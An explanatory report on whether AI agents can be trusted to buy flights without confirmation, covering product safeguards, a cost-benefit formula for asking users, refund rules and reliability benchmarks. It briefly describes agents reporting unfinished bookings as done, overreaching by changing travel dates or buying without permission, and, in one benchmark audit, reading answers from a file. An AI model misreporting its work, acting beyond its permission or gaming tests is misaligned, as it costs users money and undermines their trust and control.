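# Whether an AI agent can be trusted to book a flight without confirmation, and how its reliability compares with a competent human assistant's

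## What happens when an agent books a flight?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, calling software tools or paying, to complete a task for a user. A chatbot asked about flights to Denver can list them, while an agent can also pick one, type in the traveller's name and buy the ticket. Several companies brought such products to the public in 2026. In September, Meta released Muse, a general personal agent that also books travel. Booking.com released Lola on 29 September, as Dent (2026) reported in *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent*, and two weeks later its parent company, Booking Holdings (2026), announced a second service called Vayo. Some people were already open to using such agents. In an April 2025 survey cited in Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, 32% of American respondents said they would let an AI assistant book their flights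 or hotels.

Most of these products ask the user for confirmation before they pay. Whether they need to depends partly on what can go wrong between the user's request and the issued ticket.

### From request to ticket

Suppose a traveller in Chicago types: "Get me to Denver for a meeting on Tuesday at 10, under $400."

The agent first has to interpret this request, which leaves out a good deal. Ten is surely ten in the morning, Denver time, which is an hour behind Chicago. But it is unclear which Tuesday the traveller means, and whether they want to fly in on Monday evening or catch a dawn flight on the day. It is also unclear whether the $400 has to cover a checked bag or a return flight, which isn't mentioned. A human assistant who had worked with this traveller for a year would fill most of these gaps without noticing them. The typical mistake at this stage is getting the date wrong.

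The agent then searches for flights, and the typical mistake at this step is choosing the wrong airport. Chicago has two large airports, and a search for cheap fares to the Denver area may turn up Colorado Springs, which is more than an hour's drive away. Ambiguous place names can cause worse mistakes. 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026) relays a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller going to Naples, Italy.

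Choosing among the results means weighing price against time. The cheapest itinerary may allow only 40 minutes to change planes in Dallas, or it may land at 9:15, which satisfies "Tuesday, before 10, under $400" but gets the traveller to the meeting late. Booking too short a connection is the classic error, and a tool that sorts by price will tend to list such itineraries first.

When the agent enters the passenger details, the name has to match the traveller's identity document, so "Liz" for "Elizabeth", a dropped letter or a spouse's saved profile can cause trouble at the airport. The agent then selects a fare and any extras, such as the seats, bags and insurance that checkout pages offer before payment. The lowest fare is often non-refundable, which makes any earlier mistake more expensive.

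The typical mistake at payment is buying twice. The page hangs after the agent presses the button, so the agent assumes the payment failed and presses it again. The price may also have changed since the search, so that a $389 flight now costs $412.

Finally, the agent should check that the seller has issued a ticket. A charge on a card doesn't prove it, and the Denver traveller might otherwise discover the problem only at the check-in desk. AI assistants sometimes show a booking as confirmed while it is still pending, according to 24matins. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for a feature that lets Google's Gemini model operate the Chrome browser, also lists reporting an unfinished task as done among the possible mistakes.

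A working agent can complete most of these steps without problems. In October 2025 a reporter for Travel Weekly had Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, book a flight on Southwest's website. Comet selected the fare class, entered the reporter's details, selected the flight, paused for approval and paid with the card stored in the reporter's Southwest account. The confirmation email arrived moments later. This was an easy case because the reporter had already picked the flight and logged in. The booking didn't test whether Comet could interpret a request and choose a flight, the steps that involve most of the uncertainty in the Denver request.

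### Three ways to get the wrong ticket

When a traveller who meant to fly on Tuesday the 8th ends up with a ticket for another day, the mistake can have quite different causes.

The agent may have misread the request, taking "Tuesday" to mean the 15th instead of the 8th, and then booked the 15th correctly. It may have understood that the user meant the 8th but clicked the neighbouring square in the website's calendar. Or it may have found nothing suitable on Tuesday morning for under $400 and moved the trip to Monday evening, so the traveller now needs a hotel for a night that nobody had discussed. This last failure is overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or would have allowed without being consulted.

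Google warns that Gemini in Chrome may misunderstand what the user wants, click the wrong link or button, or complete a purchase without the user's permission.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An agent can catch a slip in execution by comparing the date on the checkout page with the date it intended. That check won't catch a misreading, because the ticket will match the agent's mistaken plan. An agent can also overreach without making any factual error, for example by knowingly choosing a Monday flight without the traveller's consent.

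Some cases are hard to classify. A traveller who always buys the cheapest seat would say that "under $400" let the agent choose the fare type, while one whose meetings tend to move would disagree, even though both could have typed the same sentence. In the Naples booking, the agent may have misunderstood which Naples the traveller meant, or understood and then picked the wrong line from a menu, and the hotel reservation looks the same either way.

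### Two routes to the airline

Agents book flights in one of two ways. Some use a website as a person would, reading the page, clicking buttons and typing into forms. Others use an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send structured requests to another. The agent sends the origin, destination, date and passenger to the booking system as labelled fields, and the system returns flights and prices in the same form.

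Muse books some flights through Duffel, a British company whose API gives access to live travel systems, according to the travel-industry outlet PhocusWire. If the user would rather buy from the airline, Muse goes to the airline's website in its own browser and prompts the user to step in for logins and approvals. The user can watch the browser as it works, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Vayo began booking flights in November 2026 and can book in the same two ways, according to 商傳媒 in *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026).

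Booking through an API should prevent many execution errors. Web forms can be difficult for agents. In an early hands-on test by TechCrunch, reported by PPC Land, Comet's assistant struggled to enter dates accurately and handle booking confirmations when it tried to reserve airport parking. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to choose a connected app over the browser wherever the app supports the task. But an API won't correct a misreading. If the agent wrongly concludes that the travel date is the 15th, it will send that date in the correct format and get a valid ticket for the wrong day.

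The routes also differ in who helps the traveller if something goes wrong with the ticket. Duffel's chief executive, Steve Domin, told PhocusWire that Duffel issues the ticket under its own agency and provides support afterwards, with human staff available around the clock for problems that self-service can't fix. If the agent books on the airline's own site, the traveller deals with the airline. The website route can also fail, because sites may block automated browsers and some airlines forbid agents.

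### Asking before, asking at the end, telling afterwards

An agent can involve the user at several points, and product descriptions tend to run them together as "staying in control".

An agent asks a clarifying question early, before it has a flight to propose, when the request leaves something open: "Do you want to fly in on Monday evening or on Tuesday morning?" In a confirmation step, the agent has chosen a flight, and it shows the user what it is about to do and waits for approval: "Tuesday the 8th, 6 a.m., nonstop from O'Hare, $230, non-refundable. Shall I buy this?" A report after the fact tells the user what the agent has already done. Examples are the email from Southwest and the audit trail of past actions that Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises.

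Clarifying questions help prevent misreadings and some overreach if the agent notices a gap in its instructions. A confirmation step can in principle stop any of the three failures, but only if the message shows the detail that is wrong. A report after booking can't prevent a failure, but it is useful when the traveller can still cancel cheaply.

Some products ask for approvals that users could mistake for confirming a booking. Gemini in Chrome shows a plan before it starts browsing, and Google tells users to check there that it has understood the prompt. In the Denver case, the user could spot the wrong Tuesday in the plan but couldn't judge the connection or the fare rules, because the agent has not chosen a flight yet. OpenAI lets users permanently allow the agent to visit a site, but states that this does not remove the need to review important actions there. Allowing an airline's site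 therefore does not give the agent permission to buy tickets from it.

### What the products do at the payment step

By late 2026, none of the five AI companies whose agents people are most likely to use (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Perplexity) had an agent that was supposed to buy a flight without confirmation by default. The companies differed in how much of the purchase they left to the agent.

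Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases and the handling of sensitive card data in all three of the browser agent's permission modes. This includes the loosest mode, in which the agent acts without pausing and without any automatic safety check. The agent could find the Denver flight, but the traveller would have to buy it.

Google mostly leaves payment to the user. Its personal agent, Gemini Spark, can research flights and start a booking, then returns the task to the user for payment (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). Google's help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, is a little less definite. According to that page, Google designed Spark to ask for review and confirmation before purchases, and Spark "may" ask the user to take control to enter payment details. Both sources describe intended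 behavior, but Android Authority reported that an onboarding screen leaked in 2026 included a warning that Spark could in some situations make purchases without asking for confirmation. AI Mode in Google's search engine does less for flights. It tracks their prices, but the booking feature described in *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent* (Sood, 2026) covers hotels in the United States.

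OpenAI has changed which booking steps its agents may carry out. In October 2025, a spokesperson told Travel Weekly that ChatGPT agent had the user take over for sensitive steps such as payment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now states that this product is no longer available and directs users to its successor, ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI, the agent there asks for confirmation in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, and may carry out the step itself if the user agrees. Some sites and some final steps still require the user to complete them. OpenAI states that the agent also asks before purchases in the separate browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app.

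Muse works in much the same way, but a technical limit backs up the confirmation. Meta has it check with the user before any purchase. Payment runs through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, and the user approves each transaction total in the chat. Stripe says that at businesses that don't accept Link, the wallet issues a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase, and Muse never sees the user's real card details. That should make an unapproved second ticket harder to buy. It does less to prevent the other mistakes in the Denver booking, because a total of $230 doesn't show whether the flight leaves on the 8th or the 15th. Catching those mistakes depends largely on what else Muse displays. Domin told PhocusWire that Meta's safeguards ensure the user "has a full understanding of what they are booking", but software can require approval without ensuring that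 the user understands the booking.

The evidence on Perplexity is older and comes from the press. Comet paused during the Southwest booking because the reporter had asked it to, so the pause isn't evidence of what it would have done otherwise. Perplexity then revised the assistant, and The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reported in late 2025 that it now pauses for permission before logins and purchases.

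Booking.com's Lola asks follow-up questions, shows live prices and availability, and completes the reservation inside the conversation, according to 24matins, which doesn't specify whether Lola seeks separate approval before charging the traveller. When a supplier refuses third-party bookings, Vayo sends travellers to the supplier's own website to make the final payment themselves, 商傳媒 reports.

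## When is it worth asking the user to confirm?

An agent that asks before every purchase takes a little of the user's time on each booking to prevent an expensive mistake on a few. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all made asking the default. Whether it is worthwhile depends on four quantities, and the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### The break-even error rate

Let p be the chance that the agent's proposed booking is wrong, whether through a misreading, a slip or overreach. Let L be the average loss from a wrong ticket, c the inconvenience of being asked, and d the chance that a user who is asked notices the mistake.

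If the agent buys without asking, the user loses p × L on average. If it asks, the user pays c every time and still bears the loss after approving a wrong ticket, which happens with probability p × (1 − d). Asking therefore costs c + p × (1 − d) × L. It is the cheaper option when

p × d × L > c

The break-even error rate, at which asking costs as much as it saves, is c / (d × L). An agent should ask the user to confirm only if it makes mistakes more often than this.

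Suppose the Denver traveller meant to fly on the 8th and the agent buys a non-refundable $230 ticket for the 15th. The traveller loses the $230 and pays $70 more for the right flight than it cost before, so L is $300. If being asked costs the user $2 (about four minutes at $30 an hour, including the interruption as well as the reading) and users notice 80% of mistakes, the break-even rate is 2 / (0.8 × 300), or about 0.8%, which is one wrong booking in 120. These inputs are illustrative, and changing them changes the answer a lot.

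| Situation | c | d | L | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket | $2 | 0.8 | $300 | 0.8% |
| Traveller notices promptly and gets a refund | $2 | 0.8 | $25 | 10% |
| Non-refundable ticket, and the fare may rise during the wait | $6 | 0.8 | $300 | 2.5% |
| Non-refundable ticket, and the user only skims the message | $2 | 0.3 | $300 | 2.2% |

The $25 in the second row covers some hassle and a slightly higher fare for the right flight. In the third row, the user is asleep or in a meeting when the agent asks, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the fare goes up by $40 before they answer, which adds $4 to the expected cost of asking.

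The careless user in the last row ends up with fewer confirmations because a question that the user barely reads prevents few mistakes. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, this user loses about $6 per booking with or without the confirmation step, and would gain more from a better agent or a refundable fare.

The formula overstates the value of confirmation by assuming that a mistake costs nothing to fix once the user has caught it. In practice, the agent has to search again and the user has to check again. If that costs $20, the break-even rate for the $300 loss rises only from 0.8% to 0.9%. The effect is much larger for the refundable ticket. If fixing a mistake costs $25 after the purchase and $20 before it, catching it early saves only $5, and the break-even rate rises to 50%.

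The other assumption is that users never reject a good booking, but some will because they misread the itinerary or hesitate until the fare has gone. If this happens to 2% of good bookings and costs $50 each time, it adds $1 to the cost of asking and raises the rate for the $300 loss to 1.25%.

### What a wrong ticket costs under the rules

L varies more from one booking to the next than any other input, and for air tickets it depends largely on whether the traveller can undo the purchase.

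In the United States, if a customer books a flight a week or more before departure, the airline must either hold the reservation at the quoted fare without payment or let the customer cancel it without penalty, for at least 24 hours (eCFR, *§ 259.5 Customer Service Plan*, as of 9 July 2026). The requirement dates from 2011 and covers airlines that fly at least one aircraft with 30 or more seats, according to the Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections* (2011).

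According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, airlines don't have to offer both refunds and holds, so whether the agent should ask first depends on which one the airline offers. If the airline gives refunds, the agent can buy immediately and then tell the traveller. The airline generally can't raise the price after the sale, and a mistake that the traveller spots quickly costs about $25. If the airline offers a hold instead, the agent can lock in the fare before asking. This removes the risk of a fare rise, so c drops from $6 back to $2 and asking becomes the better choice over a wider range of error rates.

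Because of the seven-day limit, the protection covers some booking mistakes but not others. Suppose the Denver traveller types the request on Thursday the 3rd. The correct flight on the 8th leaves in five days, so federal rules give no right to cancel it, or to cancel a ticket that the agent has moved to Monday evening. If the agent books the 15th by mistake, that flight is twelve days away, and the traveller can get the money back if the airline has chosen to offer refunds rather than holds. Some airlines go further than the law requires. The travel site Daily Passport reports that American gives full refunds on tickets booked two or more days before departure, and that Alaska needs only one day.

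The requirement also doesn't apply to tickets from online travel agencies and other third-party sellers, although they may offer something similar. If Muse books via API through Duffel's agency, the traveller depends on the seller's terms, but if it uses the airline's own website, the traveller is presumably the airline's direct customer and keeps the federal protection. Booking through the API should therefore lead to fewer mistakes, but each one may cost the traveller more.

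American airlines do not have to change a date or correct a misspelt name for free. The U.S. Department of Transportation says that cancelling and rebooking can be cheaper than paying a change fee plus the difference in fare, but warns that prices can change quickly. A refund to a credit card can take seven business days, and until it arrives the traveller has paid for two tickets. An agent asked for the cheapest ticket will tend to pick a discounted fare such as basic economy, and these fares generally have the strictest conditions.

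A right to cancel also helps only the travellers who notice the mistake in time. If half of them do, the average loss is halfway between $25 and $300, and the break-even rate is about 1.5%. If nine in ten do, it is 4.8%. The 10% in the table is therefore a best case, and getting near it takes a clear message straight after the purchase that shows the date and airport prominently. However, the travellers who would catch a wrong date in a confirmation step are probably mostly the same ones who would catch it in the email afterwards. Asking adds little for them, and it will often fail to help the others because people who would miss the mistake in the email will often miss it in the question too.

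The American rules are under review, but the 24-hour requirement has not changed so far. Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026) describes three steps the Department of Transportation took in July 2026 to reduce airlines' obligations, none of which affects that requirement. The stated aim of a forthcoming rulemaking on refunds is to narrow the definition of a cancelled flight, which would not affect travellers who cancel their own bookings.

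European law offers less help with a traveller's own mistakes. The EU's existing regulation on passenger rights covers denied boarding, cancellations and long delays, which are failures on the airline's side. A reform entered into force on 22 October 2026, but most of its rules apply only from 23 October 2027, according to SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026). Until then, the airlines' own conditions govern baggage and fares, as O'Sullivan (2026) notes in *Flights, revolution from 23 October*. The reform doesn't seem to add an American-style cooling-off period, since the summary in the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026) lists no right to cancel within 24 hours. Many European airlines allow such cancellations anyway as a courtesy, Daily Passport reports.

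The reform will make two kinds of mistake cheaper. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators object to the "punitive administrative fees" that passengers sometimes pay to correct a misspelt name. Airlines will have to correct the name for free if the passenger spots the error at least 48 hours before the journey and the flight time, date, itinerary and passenger all stay the same. An agent that types "Liz" for "Elizabeth" will therefore do almost no damage, but the rule won't help if it books the wrong date or uses a spouse's saved profile.

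Passengers will also be able to take the return flight without an extra fee even if they never used the outbound one. If an agent gets the outbound date wrong and the return date right, the traveller will have to replace only the outbound flight.

### Act, ask or do nothing

The idea of using expected value to decide when to ask the user goes back to Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper from Microsoft Research about an email assistant called LookOut. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a draft appointment without asking. A University of Wisconsin course taught by Mutlu in 2026 still presents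 the paper as the foundational framework for software that acts on its own initiative.

Horvitz starts with acting and not acting. Let G mean that the user really has the goal that the software has guessed, and let u be the value of an outcome to the user. The expected utility of acting is

p(G) × u(act, G) + (1 − p(G)) × u(act, not G)

The expression for doing nothing has the same form. On a graph with the probability of G along the bottom, each option is a straight line. The lines cross at a threshold Horvitz calls p*, and above it the software should act.

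Asking adds a third line. A question is usually a bit worse than acting if the user has the goal, but much better if the user doesn't, so the line for asking is flatter than the line for acting. There are now two thresholds. The software should do nothing below the lower one, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

The break-even formula is the upper threshold applied to a purchase. Let G mean "the user wants exactly this ticket", so that p(G) is one minus the error rate. The agent should buy without asking once p(G) exceeds 1 − c / (d × L). For the $300 loss, the agent should be at least 99.2% sure before it buys.

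The lower threshold covers a case that the formula leaves out, where the agent is so unsure of what the traveller wants that proposing a ticket wastes time. Horvitz recommends doing less in such cases but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a flight agent could list the plausible flights or ask which Tuesday the traveller has in mind.

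Horvitz also expects the thresholds to vary with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted window is more annoying then, and falls when the user is rushed, because they lose more if the software fails to help. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly, and Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly assuming a set of costs and benefits. A company that requires approval for every purchase is likewise implicitly assuming that asking is always worthwhile, however reliable the agent is and however easy the ticket is to undo.

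LookOut's mistakes did little harm, because at worst it opened a calendar or a draft that the user could close, and the user still had to save the appointment. So its method applies to booking flights better than any guidance it gives on where to set the thresholds.

### Where the arithmetic can mislead

Rare but expensive errors can change whether an agent should ask for confirmation. An agent that gets 0.5% of its bookings wrong is below the 0.8% break-even rate, so it should buy without asking. But if one wrong ticket in twenty makes the traveller miss something worth $5,000, such as a cruise departure, the average loss per wrong ticket rises from $300 to $535, the break-even rate falls to just under 0.5%, and the same agent should ask. A company could easily miss this when it tests its agent, because a few hundred bookings would contain only one or two errors, and quite possibly none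 of the expensive kind.

The formula can account for rare losses if L includes them, but a single value of L for all trips does this poorly, because the traveller often knows which trips are risky. An agent that can see "cruise leaves at 4 p.m." in the calendar should use a larger L for that flight and ask, while still booking the monthly trip to head office without asking. Losses also average out for a company across a million bookings, whereas one traveller bears the whole $5,000. Horvitz's version handles this better than a formula in dollars, because a utility can give a ruinous loss more weight than its dollar amount.

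Some people want the final say on how their money is spent. In the formula, the value they place on being asked is subtracted from c, the cost of asking. If approving the purchase is worth $3 to someone and takes $2 of effort, the net cost is negative, and the agent should ask every time, even if it never makes a mistake. Someone else may find the same question irritating, so there is good reason to let users choose the setting, as LookOut did.

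But control is more than a preference. If an agent spends $230 without the user's permission, it has done something wrong even if the ticket is perfect, yet the formula would record a loss of zero. Permission should therefore come before the formula. The agent should ask any user who hasn't delegated the decision to buy, regardless of its error rate, and use the formula to decide when to ask users who have. Users can also give permission in advance, so they can keep control over purchases without approving each one.

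The hardest problem is that usually nobody knows p for a particular booking. A company may know how often its agent fails across a set of test tasks, but the agent is less likely to fail on a nonstop flight between two familiar cities than on a three-city trip with a child and a dog. Whether the agent can recognize that difference is a separate question.

How much this matters depends on the break-even rate. A rough estimate of p is often enough when that rate is 10%. But if it is 0.8%, a tester would need to see about 360 bookings in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below it, and those bookings would have to resemble the ones real users ask for.

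Not knowing the error rate p is also a reason to ask. Suppose an agent's error rate on some kind of trip is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5%. At 0.2%, asking costs about $1.50 more than it saves, but at 5%, it costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $12. The average rate is 2.6%, well above break-even, so the agent should ask despite a 50% chance that the question is unnecessary. Error rates can't fall below zero but can be much higher than expected, so doubt about a supposedly reliable agent tends to raise the average.

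That argument weakens as evidence accumulates, and the confirmation steps supply some of it. LookOut kept learning from what its users did with their email, and a booking agent's developer could likewise count how often users reject a proposed ticket, separately for simple and complicated trips. But an approval doesn't prove that the ticket was right, so this count can miss mistakes. If 2% of proposals are wrong and users notice 80% of the mistakes, they will reject only 1.6% of proposals for being wrong. If they notice 30%, they will reject 0.6%, and a developer who takes that for the error rate will underestimate the agent's mistakes by a factor of more than three.

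## How is an agent's reliability measured?

The formula for deciding when to ask depends on the agent's error rate, and for a non-refundable ticket, the difference between 0.5% and 2% changes the answer. Published test results seldom show which figure is closer. Developers usually report an average success rate from one attempt at each task in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. That average measures capability, or whether the agent can do a task at all. A traveller who hands over a credit card also needs reliability, which means the agent gets the booking right every time, copes with small changes, warns the traveller when it may fail and does limited harm when it does.

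### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

To see whether an agent can repeat a success, researchers run each task several times and report one of two statistics. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the one working program out of ten and the rest can be discarded. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper behind a widely used test of customer service agents, introduced it for work that has to go right each time. Pass^k is more useful for flight booking because a traveller can't buy ten tickets and keep only the correct one.

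Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds s times. The estimate of pass^k is

C(s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, there are ten pairs of runs, six of them without a failure, so pass^2 is 0.6. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k), and here it equals 1, because no pair consists of two failures. The same five runs can therefore support a headline of 60% or 100%. For a whole benchmark, researchers average the result over the tasks.

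The unbiased estimate of pass^k is harsh when k is close to the number of runs, n, because it is zero whenever the number of successes, s, is less than k. An agent with 19 successes in 20 runs gets a pass^20 of zero, even though an agent with a true success rate of 95% would succeed 20 times in a row about 36% of the time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks with 20 runs each, reports (s/n)^k instead, accepting some bias to avoid those zeros.

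*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that neither estimate works unless earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. A simulation can reset the airline's database after each run, but on a real site the first attempt may buy the last seat at $230, which changes the task for the second.

The choice of statistic can reverse the ranking of two agents. *Bank-World* (2026) had agents attempt each of 25 banking tasks eight times. In one of its settings, xAI's Grok completed 20 tasks at least once and Anthropic's Claude Opus completed 17, so Grok led on pass@8, 80% to 68%. But Opus completed six tasks all eight times and Grok completed only one, so Opus led on pass^8, 24% to 4%. Google's Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times.

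An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose two agents each get 90% of test bookings right. One has a 90% chance of success on every booking. The other always succeeds on 90% of bookings and always fails on the rest, for example those with an infant on a parent's lap. Their pass^8, the average chance of getting the same booking right in all eight attempts, is 0.9^8, or about 0.43, for the first agent and 0.90 for the second.

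The predictable agent is much easier to trust with a purchase. Once its developer knows that it fails on trips with infants, the agent can ask for confirmation on those trips, or refuse them, and buy every other ticket without asking. The erratic agent would have to ask about every booking, because there is no way to tell in advance which ones it will get wrong.

This advantage exists only if somebody has found the pattern. A parent who doesn't know about it is worse off with the predictable agent, which will fail on every try. Some patterns would be hard to find, such as a failure that occurs only when the return date falls in the next month of one airline's calendar.

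### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) made the fullest attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they took four dimensions from the way engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They defined twelve metrics, scored from 0 to 1, and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

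The agents were tested on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, using files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark consisted of the 26 airline customer service tasks left in τ-bench after the researchers removed those with known errors. The protocol was to run each task five times under identical conditions, then again with paraphrased requests, altered data formats and injected faults.

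The main consistency metric is outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run had the same outcome and 0 if half succeeded and half failed. The predictable agent would score 1, and the erratic agent 0.64. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the authors wanted a measure that doesn't simply repeat the accuracy figure. The effect is visible on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answered 12.9% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash 79.2%, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

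Other consistency metrics compare an agent's runs by the types of action it took, their order, and the time and money it used. The group's announcement, AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, gave a lower range for outcome consistency, 30% to 75%, but the preprint's formula wrongly assigned zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected averages, which also cover newer models, run from 0.55 to 0.87.

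Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. For prompt robustness, the group used GPT-4o to rewrite each request in five ways, keeping the meaning but adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those in real typing. For environment robustness, they renamed data fields and changed date and time formats. For fault robustness, they made 20% of tool calls liable to timeouts, server errors and similar failures.

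The fault test does not cover double purchases. In the published pseudocode, an injected timeout replaces the action, so the agent can safely try again because the first attempt never went through. An agent that buys a second ticket whenever a payment page hangs could therefore get a perfect fault-robustness score.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing each task. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the agent is right. The group sorted runs into bands by stated confidence, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of successes, and subtracted the average gap from 1. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Take every possible pair of one successful and one failed run, and count how often the successful one had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would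 achieve. The Brier score combines the two:

1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

To assess safety, a language model read the record of each run and looked for rule violations, such as changing a booking that the customer hadn't asked to change. It rated each violation as low, medium or high severity, weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks.

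The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, so it isn't the probability that a booking will be right. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the score, no more than the consistency of the agent's running costs, which a traveller has little reason to care about. The study also excludes deliberate attacks, so a high score is no evidence that an agent can resist prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text in a web page or message as an instruction.

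### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over 24 months, agents' accuracy improved greatly but their reliability improved only slightly. Their online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, publishes the scores. The airline figures below come from its pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and those for the Gemini models come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

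| Model (release) | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
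| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose by 59 percentage points and overall reliability rose by 0.19. These raw gains exaggerate how far reliability lagged, because it started at 0.70 and could rise by only 0.30. It started high because a weak agent can fail very consistently and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. Accuracy made 74% of the gain it needed to reach a perfect score, and reliability made 63%.

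The GAIA results better support Rabanser and colleagues' conclusion. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model reached 62.8% accuracy and a reliability of 0.79 on GAIA, compared with 12.9% and 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku. The gap to a perfect score shrank by 57% for accuracy and by about a third for reliability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended web tasks give agents more ways to go wrong. If so, the reliability of agents that book through an API may be closer to the airline results, and that of agents that use airlines' websites may be closer to the GAIA results.

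The dimensions also improved by very different amounts. On the airline tasks, predictability rose from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.84 for GPT-5.5, consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.84, and robustness hardly changed because it was already 0.98. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper's explanation is that a more capable model has more ways of approaching a task, so it varies more from run to run.

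Most models handled faults and changed data formats well, but rewording the request still lowered some models' accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a prompt robustness of 0.84 on the airline tasks, meaning its accuracy fell from about 82% to 69% when the customer typed more casually. GPT-5.5's accuracy did not fall. People who book flights on their phones write things like "fri am" and leave out words, so a developer who tests an agent only on tidy requests will probably overestimate its accuracy with customers.

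These scores also depend on the software around the model. Rabanser and colleagues used one set-up per benchmark. When they audited the one for GAIA, they found that agents could get the answers from a file or from websites that had copied the benchmark, and they blocked access to both before producing the final results. The study only covers models up to May 2026, so it can't show whether later ones follow the same pattern.

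### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

An agent that recognized which of its bookings were doubtful could ask the user about those and make the rest without confirmation. This depends mainly on discrimination, one of the two kinds of predictability.

An agent that gets 80% of bookings right and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the traveller can't tell from its confidence which bookings to check. An agent that reports 60% confidence in its correct bookings and 30% in its incorrect ones is badly calibrated but far more useful, because a developer can make it ask for confirmation whenever its confidence is below 50%.

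Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models and was generally best in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved from a very low base on the airline tasks, but it did not improve on GAIA and got worse there in some of the newest models. The paper's curves show that, for most models, stated confidence carried no information about which airline tasks had gone wrong. Rabanser and colleagues name only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions, although GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 is also well above chance.

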